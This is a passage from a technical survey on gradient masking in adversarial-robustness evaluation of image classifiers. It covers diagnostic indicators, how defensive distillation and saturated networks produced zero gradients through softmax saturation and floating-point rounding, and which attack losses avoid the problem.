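| Trained on FGSM examples, 16/255 | 77% | 0% | 11.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 39% | 2.97 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity tracked the accuracy gaps best. Linearization error and gradient norm also tracked them fairly well, while robustness information tracked them worst. Plots of the loss along the gradient explain the pattern. The loss rose slowly in robust models, but in masked models it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step overshot the peak.

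The undefended network scores as badly as the masked ones, so a bad score shows only that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss nearby, not that the model masks its gradients. A good score can also mislead, because a model that is perfectly flat around each image would have no linearization error even if there were adversarial examples just beyond the flat region. Gomes judged the metrics partly by the gap between FGSM and PGD, which favors any metric that compares those two attacks. The scores also depend on the architecture, so Gomes recommends comparing each model with a robust one of the same architecture.

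### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned similar checks into an automatic procedure. Two of their six indicators run before the attack. One checks for zero or unavailable gradients. The other evaluates the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and warns if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. The average difference was at least 40% for the two defenses with noisy losses and close to zero for the other models.

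The remaining four look at the attack itself:

- Silent success: the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point that was not adversarial.
- Incomplete optimization: at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten iterations.
- Transfer failure: the attack fooled a stand-in model but not the real defense.
- Unconstrained failure: the attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation.

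Silent success was a common software fault. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last point instead of the best one. The fault affected 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer.

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 images each. Repairing the attacks reduced the defenses' accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. A standard adversarially trained model triggered none of the indicators and kept 48% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the indicators detect known faults, though researchers had already broken six of the seven defenses. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still defeat a model when no indicator is triggered.

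Their result for six other published defenses is less convincing. An unlimited attack with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But Gomes tested models from three of the six papers, and unlimited PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. The failures may therefore come from how APGD behaves without a limit.

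### Replacing the gradient with noise

Another test is whether the gradient helps the attack at all. Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient passed back through the Hyperprior compressor with a random vector and ran 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images. At 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradient, 79.22% with the random vector, and 79.20% with no attack. At 16/255, the random vector was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 76.58%, compared with 77.84% for the real gradient.

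The real gradient was therefore no better than noise. As with a zero gradient, this is evidence of masking only if adversarial examples exist. To find some, Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate the compressor. When PGD used the U-Net's gradient, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0.98%.

A similar comparison for another compressor, CRDR, shows how easily a difference in attack settings can be mistaken for masking. At 16/255, attacking with the U-Net's gradient reduced accuracy for CRDR's high-realism version to 8.0%, while attacking with the real gradient reduced it to 13.9%. Räber and colleagues took this as a sign of some masking, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the direct attack for only 10. In their own results for longer runs, the direct attack reduced accuracy to 2.5% after 100 steps.

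### Symptoms, causes and repairs

Several causes can be present at once, so the evaluator should rerun the attack and repeat the checks after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient is exactly zero or unavailable | Saturated softmax, rounding or a non-differentiable step | Attack the logits, or use BPDA |
| Gradient norms are tiny or enormous | A very deep or repeated computation | Use sign steps; if the direction is also wrong, differentiate a shorter stand-in |
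| Gradient changes between identical calls | Randomness in the defense | Use EOT, with more draws until accuracy stops falling |
| Gradient disagrees with the measured slope at every step size | Faulty backward pass or poor stand-in | Correct the code or improve the stand-in |
| Gradient matches small steps but not steps near the budget | Loss bends sharply or moves in stairs | Use many small steps and random starts, or a smooth stand-in |
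| Loss is still improving when the attack stops | Too few iterations or a bad step size | Run longer and tune the step |
| Attack finds an adversarial example but returns another point | Software keeps the last point | Keep the best point |
| Attack fools the stand-in but not the defense | Stand-in leaves out part of the defense | Include every component in the attack |
| Unlimited attack fails | Flat region, local optimum or bad settings | Check the settings, then change the loss or starting point |
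| Noise works as well as the gradient | Useless gradient, or no adversarial examples within the budget | Try a smooth stand-in or a transfer attack |

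## Defensive distillation: why it seemed to work and how it was broken

Defensive distillation trains a classifier on the output probabilities of another classifier, with a modified softmax used only during training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on MNIST from about 95% to under 0.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A year later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the distilled network still had adversarial examples about as close to the original images as before. The earlier attack had failed because the network's softmax was so saturated that its gradient rounded to zero. The original results contained several signs of this.

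### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Researchers first used distillation to compress models. A large "teacher" network labels the training data with its predicted class probabilities, and a smaller network trains on them. These probabilities carry more information than class labels. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", from which the smaller network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same architecture because they wanted a more robust model, not a smaller one.

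The procedure adds a constant $T$, the temperature, to the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. The logits 2, 0 and −1 from the earlier softmax example give probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 at $T = 20$, compared with 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at $T = 1$. The temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so it never affects which class the model predicts.

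The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a new network, the distilled network, on these probabilities, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new images.

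This requires training two networks, but it adds no cost at test time, and the defender never has to generate adversarial examples.

### The case for the defense

Papernot and colleagues based their argument on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output probability with respect to each pixel. With a softmax at temperature $T$, its entries are

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

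Papernot et al. concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry of the network's Jacobian smaller, so a small change to the image has less effect on the output. They expected the network to stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, because the reset changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

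The argument is incomplete because the probabilities in the formula also depend on $T$. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, each entry of the Jacobian is proportional to $p(1-p)/T$, which grows more than 400-fold, from about 0.000045 at $T = 1$ to 0.020 at $T = 10$. Training at a high temperature also changes the logits.

The experiments seemed to support the defense all the same. Papernot and colleagues used the saliency-map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount to move an image into a chosen class. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to move each one into all nine wrong classes, giving up on a target after changing 112 pixel values. These were the attack's success rates:

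| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The lowest figure, 0.45%, is 4 successes in 900 attempts. Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 points at any temperature.

At a temperature of 1, the distilled network still learned from the teacher's probabilities, but it had almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The defense's apparent success therefore came from the higher temperature, not from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities.

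The gradients also fell far more than a smoother model would explain. Distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient size below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues described this as a reduction by a factor of $10^{30}$ and took it as a sign that the model had become smoother. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and can't represent anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$. Many of these gradients were probably exactly zero.

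Papernot and colleagues averaged the CIFAR-10 model's confidence over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. At a temperature of 20, the average was 81.06%. The model's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on the images it classified correctly was about 99.6%. They considered this high confidence an advantage and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit the defense.

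They also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 13.79%. But the attack could change at most 112 pixels, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image. The average was so close to this limit that it probably reflects when the attack stopped rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Why the gradient rounds to zero

During training, the softmax divides every logit by the temperature $T$. Suppose an ordinary network's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than its next-highest logit. At $T = 100$, the distilled network needs a gap of 1,000 to produce the same probabilities, so training pushes its logits to about 100 times their usual size.

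At test time the division stops, but the logits remain large. For two classes with a gap of $g = z_y - z_r$, where $y$ is the correct class and $r$ is the rival, the loss and its gradient at $T = 1$ are

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-g}), \qquad \nabla_x L = -\frac{e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}}\,\nabla_x g = -p_r \nabla_x g$$

If the gap is 10, the rival's probability $p_r$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the gradient is small but usable. If the gap is 1,000, $p_r$ is about $5 \times 10^{-435}$. The smallest positive number that can be represented is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, so both round $p_r$ to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged.

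A much smaller gap between logits is enough to make the computed gradient zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 at a gap of about 17, and the rival class's rounds to 0 at about 104. Which limit matters depends on how the software computes the gradient.

The software also matters when the attacker aims for a chosen class $t$ by minimizing $-\log p_t$. The exact gradient of this loss is large when $p_t$ is tiny. But if a program computes $p_t$ before taking the logarithm, it rounds $p_t$ to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Functions that compute the logarithm of the softmax directly from the logits avoid this problem.

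The predicted class changes where $g$ crosses zero, and multiplying every logit by 100 does not move that boundary. If a distilled network were an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, both would therefore have the same adversarial examples.

Dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the loss restores the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L_T = -\frac{1}{T}\,\frac{e^{-g/T}}{1+e^{-g/T}}\,\nabla_x g$$

With a gap of 1,000 and a temperature of 100, the middle fraction returns to about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. In a scaled copy, $\nabla_x g$ is 100 times larger than in the ordinary network, which cancels the factor of $1/T$, so the attacker gets exactly the gradient of the ordinary network.

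In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) on MNIST. It was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. The gap between two logits can't exceed this norm, so typical gaps were smaller than the 1,000 in the example. They were still large enough that the wrong classes' probabilities usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as Carlini and Wagner report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The distilled network's norm varied widely, with a standard deviation of 457, so some images probably kept a usable gradient. This may be why a few attacks on distilled networks still succeeded.

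Logit size may also explain the result of a side experiment by Papernot and colleagues. They trained an MNIST network on fixed soft labels, 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the saliency-map attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They thought distillation did better because the teacher's probabilities reflect how classes relate. But if this network was trained at a temperature of 1, it needed a logit gap of only log 90, or about 4.5, to fit its labels, which is far too small to saturate the softmax.

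### Repairing the saliency-map attack

The published saliency-map attack computes its gradients from the logits, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax outputs when they attacked distilled networks. That version fails because the softmax is saturated. Using the logits avoids the saturation, but the attack still fails, for a different reason.

For each pair of pixels, the logit version computes $\alpha$, the pair's total effect on the target class's logit, and $\beta$, its total effect on all the other logits. Among pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, it chooses the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. It weights every other class equally in $\beta$, even one that the model has practically ruled out.

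Carlini and Wagner point out that raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically at zero, while lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the output greatly. Suppose a change raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects this change because $\beta$ is positive, even though the target has gained on every class with a non-negligible probability.

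They argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger, but this can't be the full explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100, so the attack would still choose the same pixels. Training at a high temperature must also change the logits in some other way, perhaps by making the logits of unlikely classes vary more relative to the rest.

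To repair the attack, Carlini and Wagner went back to the softmax outputs but divided the logits by $T$ first. They also replaced the product with a difference and considered one pixel at a time instead of pairs. With $\hat p$ for the probabilities after the division, the attack chooses the pixel with the highest value of

$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat p_t}{\partial x_j} - \sum_i \frac{\partial \hat p_i}{\partial x_j}$$

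The probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero. The rule therefore just picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

Against an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, the repaired attack made the network classify 96.4% of images as the chosen class. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by the paper's figure. The attack also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison gives no sign that distillation helps, though distillation doesn't necessarily make a network easier to attack, since Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

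Dividing by $T$ doesn't give the attacker an unfair advantage, because the finished image still has to fool the real network at temperature 1.

### An objective built on the logits

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner removed the softmax from the attack's objective altogether. Their attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network predict a chosen class $t$:

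$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The pixels must also stay within their valid range. The function $f$ is zero or less only when the network predicts $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Of the seven functions they compared, five used probabilities and two used logits. They settled on

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

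The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is behind the highest of the others. While the target is behind, the gradient of $f$ is the difference between the gradients of two logits, which remains usable whether the gap is 10 or 1,000. The constant $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by that amount. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to zero in their main tests, and used larger values to build examples on an ordinary network that also fooled the distilled one.

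Larger logits make $f$ larger, but the attack also searches for a suitable $c$, running up to 10,000 iterations of gradient descent for each value. If $f$ is 100 times larger, dividing $c$ by 100 gives the same optimization problem. An attack with a fixed $c$ cannot make this adjustment. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that the logit objective still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask gradients for this attack too.

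Even on an ordinary MNIST network, the choice of $f$ made a large difference. With randomly chosen targets, the logit objective and cross-entropy both always succeeded, but the mean L2 distance was 3.47 for the logit objective and 4.35 for cross-entropy. An objective based on the difference between two probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of some objectives is tiny near the original image and very large near an adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

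Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for three norms. The L2 attack uses the formula directly. The L0 attack, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, runs the L2 attack repeatedly and each time freezes a pixel that contributes little. The L-infinity attack penalizes only changes above a threshold. Whenever every change is below the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10%.

All three attacks succeeded on every one of 1,000 test images from each dataset, with or without distillation. But Carlini and Wagner counted any change that reached the target class as a success, however large. The 100% therefore shows only that these attacks didn't get stuck. The distances show how much the defense helped. These are the averages for randomly chosen targets:

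| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This fits the MNIST results, where distances rose by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%, though part of that may be chance variation between trained networks. Even after this increase, the mean L-infinity distance was 0.023, below the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, so an attacker with that budget could still fool the distilled network on a typical image.

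### Temperature and distance

One of the most persuasive results for the defense was that the saliency-map attack grew weaker as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated this experiment on MNIST with networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their version of the saliency-map attack also failed more often at higher temperatures, but for their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example was only −0.05.

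Raising the temperature therefore made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples further from the original inputs. A steady fall in an attack's success rate does not prove robustness, because gradually destroying the gradient has the same effect.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, ran what amounts to the same experiment without a teacher. They trained ordinary classifiers at different temperatures and then tested and attacked them at a temperature of 1. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the results were:

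| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues present the PGD results as evidence of improved robustness to untargeted attacks. They say that attacking at a temperature of 1 avoids weakening the gradients, but this setting saturates the softmax of a network trained at a temperature of 100. PGD lowered this network's accuracy by less than one point, while the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered it by almost 58.

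The accuracy figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack are probably too high as well. At a training temperature of 1, it left 19% accuracy on a network that PGD reduced to zero, so the attack was not running at full strength. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would be a better test.

High-temperature training is still used to defend text classifiers. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of such defenses, trains at a temperature of 10 and reports that higher temperatures generally improve robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a reason to doubt such results. It shows that a defender can disrupt an attack's search by setting a normally trained model's temperature far below 1 at test time. A test temperature of 0.01 has the same effect on the softmax as making the logits 100 times larger.

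### The unexplained FGSM result

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also defends against FGSM. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at a temperature of 100. They used all 10,000 test images, so chance can't explain the difference.

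Plain FGSM fails because the gradients are zero. But Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still stops FGSM after the attacker divides the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

If the distilled network were an exact scaled copy of the ordinary one, dividing its logits would have restored the same gradient signs and the same FGSM examples. High-temperature training must therefore change more than the scale of the logits. For example, the gradient at the original image might poorly predict the loss after a single step as large as 0.3.

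Other attacks make it unlikely that distilled networks were really robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found that FGSM examples built on an undistilled substitute fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. PGD on the logits also broke the distilled network that Pintor and colleagues tested. *TEAM* (2020) reports that distillation defeats FGSM, the saliency-map attack and DeepFool, but offers only marginal protection against an attack that doesn't depend on the softmax gradient.

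### The extended version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original defense masked gradients without reducing the model's error. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, so it doesn't inflate the logits in the same way.

The new version uses the teacher to measure uncertainty. It runs each training image through the teacher 20 times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, and measures how much the logits vary. The distilled network has an additional "outlier" class for suspicious inputs, an idea that Papernot and McDaniel took from earlier work including *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). If $\sigma(x)$ is the variance of the logits for an image, its new training label is

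$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest variance in the training data and the main tests use $\alpha = 0.9$. The more uncertain the teacher is about an image, the more probability the label gives to the outlier class.

Papernot and McDaniel also added a penalty on the logits to protect against very small perturbations. Anyone reproducing the method should check this term. As printed, it is

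$$-\gamma \cdot \max\Big(\max_{j \ne \text{correct, outlier}} z_j - z_{\text{correct}},\; \kappa\Big)$$

with $\kappa = 40$. For a correctly classified training image, the inner difference is negative, so the whole term is constant and has no effect on training. The formula probably contains an error.

They tested the defense only on MNIST. On clean images, the defended model was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and flagged fewer than 1% as outliers. It also correctly labeled or flagged as outliers many FGSM-type and saliency-map examples with an L2 norm below 4. A third attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, still succeeded when $\kappa$ in its objective was between 2 and 2.5.

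To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel built adversarial examples on separate networks, both defended and undefended, and applied them to the defended model. These black-box attacks did about as well as the white-box ones, so they concluded that the new defense was less likely to mask gradients. As noted earlier, such a comparison is only weak evidence against masking, and they called their evaluation preliminary.

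Later surveys repeated the claim with little new evidence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the extension as a way to address the numerical instabilities of the original. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) goes further, saying that the resulting network "proved to be less likely to suffer from gradient masking". That conclusion is based on Papernot and McDaniel's own MNIST experiments, in which one of the three attacks still succeeded.

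## Zero gradients from saturated units and floating-point rounding

A unit is saturated when its output is so close to its limit that changing the input barely affects the output. Defensive distillation saturated the softmax as a side effect of its training temperature. In 2017, Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed saturating a whole network, and a 2025 study of ballot-reading classifiers found that ordinary training can also saturate a network. In both cases the gradients were zero for numerical reasons, and a small change to the attack exposed adversarial examples.

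### Networks trained to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from the branches of biological neurons, which are often far below or far above the voltage at which they switch. They worked partly with sigmoid units, which turn an input $h$ into $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, a value between 0 and 1. To saturate these units, they added a penalty to the training loss:

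$$\lambda \sum_i \sigma(h_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(h_i)\big)$$

The penalty is smallest when every unit outputs almost exactly 0 or 1. $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is also the slope of the sigmoid, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at every unit it passes through. Training therefore shrank the gradients that FGSM and PGD depend on.

On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.25, the saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 81.71% for an adversarially trained one. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried to move images into a chosen class, with no stated limit on the perturbation. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they failed even after 30 million steps of gradient descent. They took these failures as further evidence of robustness.

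An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the failures pointed to a problem with the attack. In another experiment, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line through input space from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7. The saturated network's output stayed almost constant along most of the path, then changed abruptly. They suggested that gradient-based attackers would struggle to cross such flat regions, which fairly describes gradient masking.

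### The reply

A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks. For 97.9% of the images, the sigmoid network's gradient was exactly zero at every pixel, so FGSM left those images unchanged. The few nonzero values were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than those in an ordinary network.

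For a single sigmoid unit with input $h = 40$, the true slope is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $\sigma(40)$ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope, $\sigma(40)(1-\sigma(40))$, is zero.

Brendel and Bethge restored a nonzero gradient by replacing $\sigma(h)$ with $\sigma(gh)$, with a gain $g$ below 1. With a gain of 0.1, the same unit outputs 0.982 instead of 1, and $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is about 0.018. They used the low-gain network only to compute the perturbation, then tested the perturbed image on the original network. In their ReLU networks, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the final layer, much as Carlini and Wagner had divided a distilled network's logits by the temperature.

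| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM with repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sigmoid | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary ReLU | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge call the change in gain modest, but they report that FGSM was highly successful at gains below 0.001. At a gain of 0.001, a unit with an input of 40 outputs 0.51, so unless the inputs were in the thousands, the low-gain network was a rather different model. The result holds either way, because the images fooled the network at its original gain. The main uncertainty is that they didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, and they acknowledge that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks might have behaved differently. Later that year, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, listed saturated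 units and defensive distillation as implicit ways of masking gradients.

### Ballot readers that saturated by accident

*Busting the Paper Ballot* studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The researchers trained six models without any defense: a linear support vector machine (SVM), a three-layer convolutional network (SimpleCNN), the larger convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins. They used two training sets, one with only clearly blank or filled bubbles and another that added hundreds of thousands of artificial borderline marks.

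They ran 20 steps of PGD on three of the models, using 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that were all correctly classified, and counted the images whose gradient was exactly zero at the first step. Among models trained only on clear bubbles, ResNet-20 had a zero gradient for all 1,000 images, SimpleCNN for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the blank ones, and the SVM for none. When the training data included borderline marks, the count fell to 179 for ResNet-20 but was still 498 for SimpleCNN.

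The likely reason is that the task is easy. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, so training can go on widening the gap long after the model classifies every image correctly.

The study compares two borderline marks that look alike. ResNet-20 gave one logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, and a nonzero gradient. The wrong class's probability is about $3 \times 10^{-43}$ for the first mark and $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ for the second. Strict 32-bit arithmetic can store the smaller number at reduced precision, but some hardware and software settings round such numbers to zero.

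Even the nonzero gradient is unreliable. With two classes, where $y$ is the correct class and $r$ the other, the exact gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + p_r\,\nabla_x z_r$$

The two coefficients should be equal and opposite, but at a gap of 36.6, $p_y$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the first term becomes zero while the second stays nonzero. The attack then follows only the gradient that raises the wrong class's logit, and not the one that lowers the correct class's.

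The researchers also point to TensorFloat-32, a number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA hardware. It keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers but covers the same range, so it adds rounding error without making underflow more likely. The study also found zero gradients in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and didn't test 64-bit.

To get around the problem, the researchers replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits. These are some of the accuracies under APGD:

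| Model and training data | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
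| | Logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |

SimpleCNN's results fit the zero counts well. Under cross-entropy, about half the images survived even at the largest budget. Half the images were filled bubbles, and nearly all of these had a zero gradient.

The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had a zero cross-entropy gradient for every image, but an attack using the new loss also found no adversarial examples at 8/255. Because of the zero gradients, the failure of the cross-entropy attack was no evidence of robustness, though the model may still have been hard to fool at that budget.

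The study reports that FGSM with cross-entropy reduced this model's accuracy to 0% at the largest budget, while PGD left it at 100%. Plain FGSM can't change an image whose gradient is zero, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the study doesn't explain.

### Choosing the attack's loss

The margin loss, $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, is an untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's objective. Unlike cross-entropy, it keeps a usable gradient when the model is very confident, but the size of the gradient depends on the scale of the logits.

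*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* removes this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio and its gradient stay the same. The logits 2, 0 and −1, with the first class correct, show the difference:

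| Loss | Logits 2, 0, −1 | Logits 200, 0, −100 | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | Becomes zero |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | 100 times larger |
| DLR | −2/3 | −200/300 = −2/3 | Unchanged |

With two classes there is no third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. The ballot researchers therefore kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss. The margin loss is not protected against rescaling, but FGSM and PGD under an L-infinity limit use only the gradient's sign, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive constant.

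A similar problem affects DLR with more classes. If the second- and third-largest logits are equal, the loss is −1 however much the attacker lowers $z_y$, so the attack gets no help from lowering it. The targeted version, which aims for a class $t$, avoids a constant loss by averaging two logits in the denominator:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

This version needs at least four classes.

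Across 43 models, PGD with momentum left average accuracy at 54.84% using cross-entropy, 50.42% using the margin loss and 50.47% using DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so the paper recommends DLR as more stable.

Another option is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared the options on neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defense. PGD left the defense with 79.12% accuracy using cross-entropy, 45.10% using DLR and 40.07% using the margin loss. Dividing all the logits by the gap between the top two, and treating that gap as a constant when differentiating, reduced the cross-entropy figure to 40.15%. Recalculating an "optimal" scale at every step lowered it only slightly further, to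 40.12%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for neural level sets, where the loss of gradient was extreme. But rescaling also lowered the accuracy of many adversarially trained models by two or three points, even though such models usually have much smaller logit gaps. The attack's improvement on these models probably has another cause, such as a change in how much weight it gives to each wrong class.

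### Imbalanced gradients

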